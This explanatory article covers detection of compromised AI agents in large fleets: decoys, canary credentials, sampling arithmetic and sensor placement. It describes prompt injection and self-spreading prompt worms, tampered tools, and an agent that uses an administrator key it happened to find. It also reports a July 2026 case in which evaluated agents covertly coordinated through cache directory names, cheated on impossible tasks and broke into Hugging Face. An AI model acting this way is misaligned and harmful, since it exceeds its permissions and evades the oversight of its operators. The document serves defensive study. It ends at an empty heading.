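# Early-Warning Tripwires for Detecting Compromised AI Agents in Deployed Fleets

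## What is a tripwire for a fleet of AI agents?

In computer security, a tripwire is a sensor that alerts on an event that should not occur in authorised work. Security teams have used tripwires against human intruders and self-spreading programs for decades. Typical examples are a fake password that nobody has reason to type and a server that no employee has reason to contact. Tripwires are also useful to organisations that run large numbers of AI agents, because nobody can inspect thousands of agents closely, and a few well-placed sensors may be able to warn of a compromise in the fleet.

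### Agents, hosts and the fleet

An AI agent is software in which a generative AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding turns the model's output into tool calls, runs them and returns the results to the model, which then picks its next step. A coding agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains a bug, can open the files, edit them, run the tests and submit the change, and it may do all this with little or no human oversight.

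Agents run on hosts, which are machines or isolated parts of machines (containers or sandboxes). A host may run one agent or many. A fleet is all the AI agents an organisation runs, plus the machines and shared services they use. The definition includes shared services because they connect agents that otherwise have no contact with each other.

A hypothetical software company runs 10,000 coding agents, 20 on each of 500 hosts. All the agents share three services. They take tasks from a ticket queue, where staff and customers file bug reports, fetch code libraries from a package cache, which stores downloaded software locally, and get passwords and keys from a credential store. If human reviewers spent five minutes a day on each agent's activity record, they would need about 830 hours a day, a full working day for more than 100 people.

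So the company relies on sensors. A sensor is anything that records activity at one point in the fleet and can raise an alert. One example is a program that logs which files the agents open on one host. It covers twenty agents, or 0.2% of the fleet. Another is a monitor in front of the credential store, which records requests from every agent in the company but nothing else about them.

### Three routes to compromise

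A compromised agent is one that acts outside its authorised task, whatever the cause. Some writers use the word more narrowly. NIST's notice refers to "uncompromised models" that pursue the wrong objectives, and *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by an engineer with a background in intrusion detection, does not count an agent as compromised when it merely follows instructions that someone hid in the material it reads. The broad sense is the practical one for a sensor, because any of these causes can produce the same unauthorised file access.

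In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for securing agents, traces the weakness to the fact that trusted instructions and untrusted content enter the same context window, the language model's working text, with no clear boundary between them. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested such attacks in a simulated bank. A user there might ask the agent to send $50 to Alice, while a line planted in the data the agent reads orders a transfer of $500 to a different account. An agent that obeys the planted line makes the transfer with its own valid access. At the invented company, an attacker could plant such a line in a customer's bug report.

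The second route is through the parts the agent is built from. An attacker may have trained a hidden behaviour into the model or tampered with a tool. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that people install skills (packaged instructions for agents) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol) from the internet with no signing or scanning. Suppose a developer at the company adds a free tool that formats release notes. It formats them well, but on every run it also copies the host's access keys to an outside server. A filter that searches tickets and web pages for injected instructions would miss this, because they contain none.

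An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. Agents often run with all the file permissions of the developer who started them, and the essay describes how an agent may come across credentials and reason that they are relevant to its work. For example, an agent told to repair a failed software release might lack the necessary permission, find an administrator's key in an old configuration file, and use it. The release would go out, and the user might never learn how. In a far more serious case, according to OpenAI, agents it was evaluating broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

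NIST divides the risks in much the same way, except that it groups poisoned training data with prompt injection and puts models with planted backdoors in a separate category.

### Why prevention is not enough

An organisation can guard against compromised agents by narrowing each agent's permissions, filtering what it reads and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. The argument for adding detection is old. In *Honeypots*, the security specialist Spitzner (2003) expected prevention to fail at times however secure the organisation, and saw detection as the way to identify those failures.

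Neelou and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully eliminate prompt injection in agents, because the weakness lies in the design of the models. Preventive defences can also make agents less useful. Rassul and Rashid's review of earlier defences includes TaskShield, which checks whether an agent is staying on its task. It lets through only about 2% of attacks but also blocks roughly 30% of legitimate requests. CaMeL, also in the review, tracks which data influenced each action and offers provable guarantees, but it lowers the share of tasks that agents complete from 84% to 77%. A company might reasonably choose a defence that lets more attacks through so that its agents can do more legitimate work.

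Even a low attack success rate matters in a large fleet. The lowest rate in the same review is 1.3%, for a system called DRIFT. If a planted ticket reached 1,000 of the company's agents and that rate held, about thirteen of them would obey it. But the rate comes from benchmark tests, and the average could mislead. Agents that run the same model tend to share its weaknesses, so a text that fools one of them may fool hundreds. Attackers also adapt. Rassul and Rashid cite a study in which attackers who knew the defence in place got past all twelve systems tested. When a purely preventive defence fails, it also raises no alert that an agent has changed course.

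Ordinary activity logs are not enough on their own to detect a compromised agent. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of decoy systems and language models, explains that malicious activity is hard to distinguish from benign activity in network logs because the volume is enormous and a single entry often contains too little information to judge. A tripwire narrows the search to events that should hardly ever happen.

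Detection is limited because, as *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes, the agent has already misbehaved by the time the alert arrives. If one stolen key is enough to do the damage, an alert about the theft helps only with what happens afterward.

### Decoys and behavioural sensors

Tripwires fall into two families. One is the decoy, a fake tool, file, account or service with no authorised use, so any contact with it is suspect. Rassul and Rashid put fake tools into an agent's tool list, including one named "export_all_user_data", reasoning that no legitimate task would call for it. They also planted fake credentials. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, suggests leaving a fake key for Amazon's cloud service in what looks like a backup of a real credentials file. Such a key is a canary credential, a fake key or password that raises an alert when someone tries to use it. An agent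 that reads the file and copies the key but never tries it triggers no alert, unless a separate sensor monitors the file itself.

A behavioural sensor compares activity with a baseline, a record of normal activity, and uses no fakes. If the company's agents usually request two or three credentials per ticket and one agent requests forty, the sensor raises an alert, even if all forty requests were permitted. Some baselines are statistical. TraceAegis, another system in Rassul and Rashid's review, learns the usual sequences of tool calls and flags unusual ones. Other baselines are lists written by hand. Rassul and Rashid's own system checks the accounts in bank transfers against a list of known accounts and flags any that are missing.

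A defender can use a decoy without defining what normal work looks like. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes this as the main advantage of decoys, since legitimate agents do so many different things. The drawback is that a decoy records only activity that touches it, which Spitzner called a "limited view". A hijacked coding agent that inserts a security flaw into the file it was assigned to edit may never touch a decoy. A behavioural sensor might catch that agent, but it will also flag an uncompromised agent with an unusual task.

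### From honeypots to honeywords

Both the idea and its vocabulary come from the defence of ordinary computer networks. A honeypot is a decoy computer system set up for intruders to attack. Bridges and colleagues date the tactic to at least the 1980s, and Spitzner credits Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* and Bill Cheswick's paper *An Evening with Berferd* with introducing it. Stoll planted files to track a German hacker through the systems the hacker was breaking into, and included a postal address where he could write for more documents.

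Stoll's decoys were files rather than computers, and for years decoys of this kind had no common name. In February 2003 Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the name "honeytokens" in a message to an intrusion detection mailing list. He asked why the method should be restricted to machines and networks when accounts and documents could do the same job. Spitzner (2003) forwarded the message to the honeypot mailing list in *HoneyTokens*. Paes de Barros was replying to Spitzner's argument that a honeypot might produce five or ten alerts a day where other detection tools produced 5,000, figures Spitzner offered only as an illustration.

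An article published by Symantec (2003) later that year developed the idea. Its best-known example is a hospital database containing a record for a nonexistent patient named John F. Kennedy. Hundreds of employees have valid access to the database, and it is hard to write rules for which records each of them may open, but nobody has a medical reason to open that one. The article recommends honeytokens mainly against insiders, who already have legitimate access. An AI agent also has legitimate access, so it is much more like the hospital employee than a burglar. The article also warns that contact with a honeytoken does not prove malice, because it may come from a confused employee.

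Early warning for whole networks came out of efforts to stop worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Provos (2004), in *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, explained that honeypots suit this work because many worms scan the network at random for new victims and so run into decoys without bait. HoneyStat, a system from the same year, used automated honeypots spread over many network addresses to give a local network its own early warning, where earlier methods had needed statistics from very large sets of monitored machines. A HoneyStat node raised an alert when something corrupted its memory, wrote to its critical files or opened unexpected network traffic. The system then examined the traffic before the alert to work out whether a worm had caused it. AI agents are harder to catch this way because they go where their task or an attacker's instructions lead, so a decoy in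 an arbitrary part of the fleet may go unvisited for a long time.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applies decoys to stolen password files. A system normally stores each password in scrambled form, but a thief who takes the file can often unscramble it. Under the paper's scheme, the file holds, say, twenty entries for each account: the real password and nineteen fakes, called honeywords. If a thief unscrambles all twenty but can't tell which is real, a login attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of setting off an alarm. The alarm runs on a separate, hardened server called the honeychecker, which stores only the position of each account's real password. Someone who controls the main system therefore does not automatically control the alarm. This separation matters a great deal when the suspect is an agent with access to its own logs.

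The question of how well these methods carry over to AI agents is newer. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's notice widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. Experiments with decoys for agents have begun, though *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few include a comparison group without decoys.

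### Detection delay, false alarms and lead time

Detection delay is the time from the first unauthorised act to the first alert. Suppose one of the company's agents reads a planted ticket and, at 10:05, opens a credentials file unrelated to its task. At 10:25 it tries a key from the file, and the key is a canary. Zeltser reports that alerts from one widely used type of canary key arrive between 2 and 30 minutes after the attempt, because they pass through the cloud provider's logs. The security team therefore gets the alert between 10:27 and 10:55, a detection delay of 22 to 50 minutes. A faster alert system could not reduce the delay below 20 minutes, because the agent did not touch the tripwire until 10:25.

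A false alarm is an alert raised by authorised activity. Decoys produce some false alarms, though fewer than most sensors. Zeltser calls decoy web links the noisiest kind, because people click on them and automated programs that index documents or test code fetch every link they find. On a machine that several developers share, one may find a planted key and try it for legitimate work. Even rare mistakes add up in a fleet. If each of the 10,000 agents triggered a decoy by mistake once a year, the company would receive about 27 false alarms a day.

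Lead time measures the benefit of choosing sensor positions by how much earlier the chosen sensors give warning than a random sample of the fleet would. Suppose that monitoring ten randomly chosen hosts would give the company its first alert six hours after an attack began, on average. If monitoring ten hosts chosen for their position in the fleet gave the alert after one hour, their lead time would be five hours. Poorly chosen positions can have zero or negative lead time. Even a long lead time does not guarantee a warning in time. In this example, an attacker who empties the credential store in the first ten minutes would finish before either set of sensors raised an alert.

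## How much can a few sensors reveal about a whole fleet?

A few sensors can reveal a widespread compromise with near certainty, but they will probably miss one that involves a single agent. The number of sensors an organisation needs depends mainly on the share of agents compromised, and very little on fleet size. The calculations below rest on two generous assumptions: each sensor watches one agent and always detects a compromise there, and the organisation picks the watched agents at random.

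### A compromise that is already present

Suppose that a share p of the agents in a fleet is compromised. An agent picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p. If the organisation picks n agents independently, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one sensor sits on a compromised agent is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 of the software company's 10,000 agents are compromised, p is 1%. One sensor has a 1% chance of detecting the compromise, and 100 sensors have a 63% chance. It takes 299 sensors to reach 95%.

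When p is small, a 95% chance of detection requires an n of about 3/p. This comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is close to −p when p is small. The approximation gives 300 when p is 1% and 30 when p is 10%, where the exact answer is 29. For a 99% chance of detection, the 3 in 3/p becomes about 4.6.

The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so a company with a million agents, 1% of them compromised, would also need 299 sensors. It slightly overestimates the number needed because it allows the same agent to be picked twice, but the error matters only when sensors cover a large part of the fleet.

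A small compromise is much harder to detect. If only one agent in a fleet of 10,000 is compromised, 300 sensors have a 3% chance of including that agent, and the company would need 9,500 sensors to raise the chance to 95%.

A security team can use the same arithmetic to interpret an absence of alerts. If 1% or more of the fleet were compromised, 300 sensors would have at least a 95% chance of raising an alert. If none of them does, that is good evidence that the share is below 1%, but in this fleet there could still be dozens of compromised agents. The team can also use the sensors to estimate roughly how many agents are compromised. If six of the 300 watched agents turn out to be compromised, the best estimate for the whole fleet is 200, with a 95% range of roughly 75 to 430.

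### A compromise that spreads

Some compromises spread from agent to agent, which gives the sensors repeated chances to detect them. If sensors cover a fraction f of the fleet and the compromise spreads to agents at random, each new victim has probability f of being monitored. The first alert then comes, on average, at victim 1/f, and the chance of no alert after k victims is (1 − f)^k. With 300 sensors on 10,000 agents, f is 3% and the first alert comes, on average, at about the 33rd victim. Of the outbreaks that grow large enough, half will have raised an alert by the 23rd victim and 95% by the 99th, when about 1% of the fleet is compromised.

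Converting a victim count into elapsed time requires a growth rate. If the number of victims starts at one and doubles every hour, the outbreak reaches its 33rd victim after about five hours and its 99th after about six hours and 40 minutes. If the number doubles every ten minutes, those times fall to about 50 and 66 minutes.

When an outbreak doubles steadily, adding sensors brings the first alert forward only a little. Doubling their number to 600 halves the average number of victims before the first alert, to about 17, but the alert comes only one doubling period earlier, which is an hour in the slow outbreak and ten minutes in the fast one. Slow alerts can therefore allow many more victims. The canary keys that Zeltser describes can take 30 minutes to produce an alert, and in that time the fast outbreak would grow from 33 victims to 264.

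### Early warning for internet worms

Network researchers did similar calculations for worms two decades ago. Some worms, such as Code Red, which spread in 2001, try network addresses at random. A network telescope is a block of addresses with little or no legitimate traffic, so almost anything arriving there is suspect.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, give the chance that a telescope records at least one attempt from an infected machine within T seconds as 1 − (1 − p)^(rT). Here p is the share of all addresses that the telescope monitors and r is the number of attempts the machine makes per second. The product rT is the total number of attempts, so it plays the part that n plays in the fleet formula. The average wait is 1/(rp) seconds. For a machine that makes ten attempts per second, they calculated these waits:

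| Share of all addresses monitored | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 1 in 65,536 | 1.82 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 1 in 16.8 million | 19.4 days | 58.2 days |

These short waits depend on a very active worm. Moore and colleagues point out that a machine that makes only ten attempts has less than a 4% chance of reaching even the largest telescope in the table. A hijacked AI agent that writes to a handful of other agents is closer to that case than to Code Red.

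A telescope also receives stray traffic from faulty or badly configured machines, so a single hit proves little. In *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2005) designed a warning system to deal with this problem. Some of its monitors log traffic arriving at unused addresses. Others log traffic leaving local networks to measure how fast an infected machine sends out infection attempts. All of them report to a warning centre at regular intervals, once a minute in most of the simulations.

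The warning centre looks for a trend rather than a burst. When the count of suspicious attempts stays above a threshold for three intervals in a row, the centre starts a Kalman filter, which estimates the growth rate of the traffic and updates that estimate as noisy measurements come in. A worm grows exponentially at first, so the estimate settles near a constant positive value, while with ordinary noise it settles near zero.

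Zou and colleagues tested the design on simulated outbreaks. Their monitors covered about one in 4,096 of the internet's addresses. Each machine infected with the simulated Code Red worm tried about 358 addresses per minute, so it would hit a monitored address about once every 11 minutes. In the run they describe in detail, the filter started at minute 128. By minute 157 its estimate had stabilised, and the worm had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable machines. The worm did not reach 80% until minute 400, so the warning would have come about four hours earlier.

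A fleet operator could look for the same kind of trend, such as a steady rise in the number of agents that touch decoys. But more agents are compromised while the operator waits for a trend to appear. If 3% of the fleet is monitored, the third alert comes, on average, when the 100th agent is compromised.

### How far instructions have spread between agents

A prompt injection can spread through ordinary text, without the software flaws that worms exploit, if the agent that obeys it also copies it into something another agent will read. In two early demonstrations described in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Morris II showed that self-copying prompts can cause worm-like cascades in applications built on generative AI, and Prompt Infection showed that malicious instructions can pass directly between language models. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) likens the spread in Prompt Infection to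 an epidemic, but operators also need to know how far such an attack gets.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this in simulated groups of people who each have a personal AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact each other, but their users exchange documents. An attacker plants instructions in one document. An assistant that reads it stores the instructions in its memory and later works them into a new document, which infects the next assistant that reads it. In the main version of the attack, the assistant also sends each new document to the attacker's web service, which inserts a fresh copy of the full instructions.

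In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of the agents, even with the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna, and spread through chains of up to eight hops.

How soon an alert would come depends on how many others each agent infects. If every victim in the software company's fleet infected two more agents in the next round of document exchange (an assumed figure), the outbreak would reach its 33rd victim in the fifth round. That would be the fifth day with one round a day, or less than half an hour with one round every five minutes. An outbreak can also die out early, because the instructions stop spreading at any assistant that fails to store or reproduce them. An outbreak that ends after three victims has only a 9% chance of reaching any of the 300 sensors.

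The researchers measured the spread in simulated workflows, using attack texts they had tuned separately for each model. The main attack also requires agents that can send documents to any outside service, and a company can block such transfers.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them try to persuade others. In one experiment, they placed an infected agent in a team of six coding agents. In another, they ran chains of brief meetings between pairs of agents and erased each agent's working context after every meeting, so an idea survived only if the agent had saved it to a file. They calculate that if an infected agent converts a share q of the agents it meets, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than 1/q others, or more than five at a conversion rate of 20%. They consider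 the risk real but limited for now, partly because the ideas spread much less well when they had to pass through an intermediate agent.

Sensors may work better on agents with many contacts than on agents picked at random. *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (Sun, Axhausen and colleagues, 2014) simulated outbreaks among about three million bus users in Singapore and found that monitoring the 0.01% with the most contacts gave substantial and reliable lead time.

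### Random sensors and chosen targets

The formulas require only that either the company's choice of which agents to watch or the attacker's choice of victims be random. If the company picks the watched agents at random and keeps the choice secret, each victim has a 3% chance of being watched, whatever order the attacker follows. The formulas fail when the attacker knows where the sensors are, or when the sensors sit in a regular pattern that the attack happens to avoid.

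When Zou and colleagues simulated a second worm, they detected many more infected machines by scattering the monitored addresses. The worm was modelled on the Blaster worm of 2003, which works through addresses in sequence from a starting point instead of at random. Monitors in 16 large blocks of addresses recorded fewer than 0.1% of the infected machines. When the researchers divided the same number of addresses into 1,024 small blocks, the monitors recorded up to nearly 4%, and the system could detect the worm before it had infected 1.3% of the vulnerable machines.

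The same thing can happen in a fleet. The company could watch 300 agents by monitoring every agent on 15 of its 500 hosts, or one agent on each of 300 hosts. Suppose a tampered tool compromises all 20 agents on each of five hosts, for a total of 100 agents, or 1% of the fleet. The basic formula gives 300 sensors a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the sensors are concentrated on 15 hosts, the real chance is only about 14%, because agents on the same host are all compromised or all clean. If the sensors are spread over 300 hosts, the chance is about 99%.

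Random sampling works poorly against an attacker who needs only one particular agent. If a single agent has permission to publish software releases, an attacker can compromise that agent alone, and 300 randomly placed sensors will miss the attack 97% of the time. The company has to watch either that agent directly or the release system it uses.

### Shared models and shared prompts

Agents can also fail together because they run the same model or follow the same standing instructions. This correlation makes it easier for a random sample of sensors to detect a successful attack. Suppose an attack text sent to the whole fleet compromises 1% of the agents on average. If the agents fail independently, each text compromises about 100 of the 10,000 agents, and the company needs 299 sensors. If the agents are identical, the same average could mean that one text in 100 compromises every agent and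 the rest compromise none. A single sensor would then be enough to detect the successful attack.

Real fleets presumably fall in between, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found sharp differences between models. An idea promoting AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to it. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions also made them almost completely immune. If a company uses the same model and instructions everywhere, almost all of its agents may therefore be vulnerable to a given attack, or almost none. If half the fleet is compromised, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen sensors is too.

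A large compromise is easy to notice when agents tend to fail together, but the alert may still come too late to help much, because a text that fools every agent can compromise thousands of them at once.

Small groups inside a fleet need their own sensors. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 agents run a different model and an attack compromises 20 of them. The 300 random sensors would include only about six agents from that group and would have about a 45% chance of catching the attack. Assigning 29 sensors to the group instead would raise the chance to at least 95%.

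### Sensors that miss what is in front of them

A sensor on a compromised agent may miss the compromise. If each sensor recognises a share s of the cases it meets, independently of the others, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n. With s at 50% and p at 1%, the company needs 598 sensors instead of 299. In a spreading outbreak, the first alert comes at victim 67 on average, instead of victim 33.

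Sensors probably don't miss attacks independently of one another, because they usually share detection rules. If an attack has a 50% chance of evading a rule that every sensor uses, 10,000 sensors will still miss it half the time. Varied sensors are better protection than more copies of the same one. Looser rules would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

Instructions that spread are especially hard to catch with rules that look for known text. In the longer chains run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents often passed an idea on in their own words, and in some chains the original message faded while the tendency to spread stayed just as strong. A rule written for the first version could miss the later ones. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* is easier to match because the attacker's service puts the same text into every document.

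### The July 2026 agents as a sample

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides real numbers for the formula. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the total number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands", so the totals used here are illustrative. If the total was 20,000, the 1,200 participants made up 6% of it, and OpenAI would have had to watch 49 randomly chosen agents closely to have a 95% chance of including at least one participant. If the total was 50,000, the share was 2.4% and OpenAI would have had to watch 124. For the same chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers,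 it would have had to watch 85 agents in the first case and 213 in the second.

Those figures count everyone who took part over several days, so an early warning would have been harder to get. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours, 76 had. A sample of 50 agents out of 20,000, or 125 out of 50,000, would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one of the first 53 and a 17% chance of including at least one of the first 76. The true chances were probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI launched some of the agents later, so the early posters were a larger share of those already running.

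Steady doubling is also a poor model of this case, because the board gained 53 posters in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three. Agents found the board on their own while using a shared package repository, and many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

Agents did not join the attack at random. About 95% of those that took part ran the same internal research model, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible in this way. A random sample of all the agents would still have worked, because only the sampling has to be random. A sample drawn only from agents running other models could have missed nearly all of the attack.

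The arithmetic also assumes that whoever watched an agent would have understood what it was doing. The agents left messages by creating directories in the repository's cache, which required only the permissions they needed to install software, so a sensor that recorded only contact with the repository would have logged thousands of authorised visits. Recording the directory names at the repository would have captured nearly all the messages, without anyone having to choose which agents to watch.

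## Where should the sensors be placed?

The best places for sensors are usually points that many agents share, such as a package cache or a credential store. The best choice among them depends on which attacks the organisation expects, and on whether it most wants to catch many attacks, catch them early or limit the damage. An organisation can place sensors at random without knowing how its agents are connected. To do better, it needs a map of those connections, or at least a way to find well-connected points without one.

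### Three goals that can conflict

Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, start from a list of possible attacks, called scenarios. For each scenario, the defender works out when the attack would reach each position in the network. The detection time for a set of sensors is the earliest time at which the attack reaches any of them, or infinity if it reaches none. The defender also decides how much harm an attack does if it goes undetected until time t. The score of a set of positions A in scenario i is the harm that the sensors prevent:

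R_i(A) = π_i(∞) − π_i(T(i, A))

Here T(i, A) is the detection time and π_i is the harm, which Krause and colleagues call the penalty. The defender weights each score by the probability of its scenario and looks for the k positions with the highest sum.

The penalty depends on the defender's goal. A defender who wants to catch as many attacks as possible sets the penalty at one for an undetected attack and zero for a detected one. A defender who wants to minimise delay uses the detection time, up to some limit, and one who wants to contain the spread uses the number of agents compromised before the alert.

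These goals can favour different positions. Suppose the software company expects ten equally likely attacks and can afford one sensor. Three are fast attacks that arrive in tampered libraries and compromise 1,000 agents an hour each. The other seven are slow, compromising ten agents an hour each. Without an alert, staff notice and stop any attack after eight hours. A sensor at the credential store would detect every attack except one of the slow ones, but only after four hours, because the attackers ask for unusual keys late. A sensor at the ticket queue would detect six of the slow attacks after 30 minutes, and a sensor at the package cache would detect the three fast ones after 30 minutes.

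| Position | Attacks detected | Average delay | Average number of agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential store | 9 of 10 | 4.4 hours | 1,232 |
| Ticket queue | 6 of 10 | 3.5 hours | 2,411 |
| Package cache | 3 of 10 | 5.75 hours | 206 |

Each sensor position is best on one measure. A sensor at the package cache detects the fewest attacks and takes the longest on average to detect them, but it limits the damage most because it catches the attacks that spread quickly.

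A company might also need to detect an attack before a deadline, such as the time an attacker would need to empty the credential store. In *Adaptive Test Allocation for Outbreak Detection and Tracking in Social Contact Networks*, Batlle, Bruna and colleagues (2020) look for the sensor positions most likely to detect an outbreak before a set time, and for the fewest sensors that would achieve a chosen probability of doing so. With a deadline of one hour, a sensor at the credential store in the example would be useless, while one at the ticket queue would have a 60% chance of detecting the attack in time.

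A company that can't settle on one goal can look for a placement that does reasonably well on several. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) developed an algorithm for such problems in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

With more than one sensor, the company also has to consider overlap. In a simpler example, the company chooses two of four possible sensor positions to detect as many of five attack scenarios as it can.

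| Position | Scenarios detected |
|---|---|
| Package cache | 1, 2, 3 |
| Credential store | 3, 4 |
| Ticket queue | 1, 4, 5 |
| One host | 2 |

The greedy algorithm adds one sensor at a time, always choosing the position that improves the score most. The cache and the queue each cover three scenarios, more than any other position. If the company starts with the cache, the queue would add two scenarios (4 and 5), the credential store would add one (4), and the host would add none. The company therefore chooses the queue next, and the two sensors cover all five scenarios. Starting with the queue leads to the same pair.

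The credential store detects two scenarios on its own, adds one once the cache has a sensor, and adds nothing once the queue has one too. Mathematicians call a score with such diminishing returns submodular. For any set of positions A, any larger set B that contains it, and any position s outside B,

F(A ∪ {s}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {s}) − F(B)

A new sensor adds at least as much to a small set of sensors as it does to a larger set that includes the small one. Ranking positions by their individual scores ignores the overlap between sensors. If the company had a second cache that mirrored the first, both would rank at the top, but a sensor on each would still cover only three scenarios.

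The company can't try every combination, because there are about 2.5 × 10^20 ways to choose ten of its 500 hosts. The greedy algorithm calculates fewer than 5,000 scores. If the score is submodular and never falls when the company adds a sensor, the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

The guarantee follows from diminishing returns. At any stage, adding all k positions of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best possible score, so at least one of them must close 1/k of the gap or more on its own. The greedy algorithm picks a position at least as good as that one. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy choice therefore reaches at least about 63% of the best score, or at least 75% with only two sensors. Krause and colleagues note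 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The greedy algorithm often does much better than its guarantee. Batlle and colleagues tested it on a network of seven people, where they could check every pair. The best pair detected an outbreak before the deadline with probability 0.442. The greedy algorithm chose two entirely different people and achieved 0.438, while the 63% guarantee ensured only 0.279.

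Even the greedy algorithm is slow on very large networks, because it recalculates the gain from every position at every step. *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* (2013) describes a faster "lazy" version that Leskovec and colleagues used in 2007, building on earlier work by Minoux. A position's gain never increases as the set grows, so its old gain is an upper limit on its new one. The algorithm sorts the positions by their old gains and recalculates only the top one. If the new gain is at least as large as the other positions' old gains, the algorithm selects that position without recalculating the rest. In the example with five scenarios, the queue's gain falls from three to two after the company chooses the cache. The credential store's old gain was also two, so its new gain can't be higher than the queue's and doesn't need to be recalculated. In the worst case, the lazy version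 saves no time.

Leskovec and colleagues studied how to detect contamination in water networks and which blogs to read to detect stories as they spread. A blog can act as a sensor because, like a water-quality monitor, it records something that started elsewhere. According to Batlle and colleagues, this work treated the course of each spread as fixed. They extended the approach to outbreaks that depend partly on chance by running many simulations and recording when each person first becomes detectable. A set's estimated score is the share of simulated outbreaks that reach at least one of its members before the deadline. Batlle and colleagues proved that this estimate is submodular too, so the 63% guarantee still applies.

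A fleet operator could do the same with simulated attacks, but the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. For example, if the operator's simulations don't include tampered tools, its placement could score close to 100% and still miss every attack of that kind.

### Finding well-connected sensors without a map

Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, proposed a way to choose sensors without mapping the network. They pick people at random, ask them to name their friends, and monitor the friends. On average the friends are better connected than the people who named them, because someone with many friends is more likely to be named. Well-connected people tend to catch an infection sooner, because they are fewer steps away from everyone else.

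The size of the advantage depends on how unevenly contacts are distributed. If people have μ contacts on average, with variance σ², their friends have an average of μ + σ²/μ. Suppose 90% of a population have two contacts each and the other 10% have 22. The average person has four contacts, but the average friend has 13. If everyone had four contacts, their friends would also have four, and there would be no advantage.

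Christakis and Fowler tested the method during the flu outbreak at Harvard College in late 2009. They followed 319 randomly chosen students and 425 students whom that group had named as friends. Based on diagnoses by medical staff, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). In a day-by-day analysis, the difference became statistically significant on day 16, which was 46 days before the peak.

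The lead was much shorter, at 3.2 days, when the researchers used the students' self-reported symptoms. By that measure 32% of the students had flu, compared with 8% by medical diagnosis. The lead time therefore depends on what the sensor records as well as where it is.

The researchers also asked students how popular they thought they were, but students who rated themselves highly were not diagnosed significantly earlier. Each additional nomination as a friend by another student moved the diagnosis curve 5.7 days earlier. The number of friends a student named did not have this effect, but most students named three, the maximum allowed, so there was little variation to measure.

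The friend method does not work on every network. In *Forecasting the Flu*, Shao, Hossain and colleagues (2016) simulated outbreaks on the Oregon router graph, a map of connections between internet networks, and on a synthetic contact network of about 2.1 million people in Miami. On the Oregon graph, the outbreak peaked an average of 11 days earlier among the friends than in the random group over 100 runs. On the Miami network, there was no lead time. Shao and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that the lead time does not depend on the shape of the network, and for never defining exactly what the choice of sensors should optimise.

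The two networks differ in how concentrated their links are. The best-connected point on the Oregon graph has 2,312 links, against an average of about four, while the best-connected person in Miami has 425 contacts, against an average of about 50. Sen, Pal and Sengupta (2021), in *Social Sensors in Epidemiological Networks via Graph Eigenvectors*, explain that the friend method does better in star-like networks, where a few central points have very many links.

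The friend method can still work in city networks, however. Sun and colleagues found that monitoring friends gave a substantial lead in simulated outbreaks among Singapore bus users. The average passenger had about 239 contacts during the week, while the average friend had 442. This result isn't directly comparable with the Miami one, because Shao and colleagues compared the dates of the peaks, while Sun and colleagues compared infection times during early growth. The friend method is a reasonable choice when nobody has a map of the network, but an operator can't count on a particular lead time.

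### Random, high-contact and optimised placement

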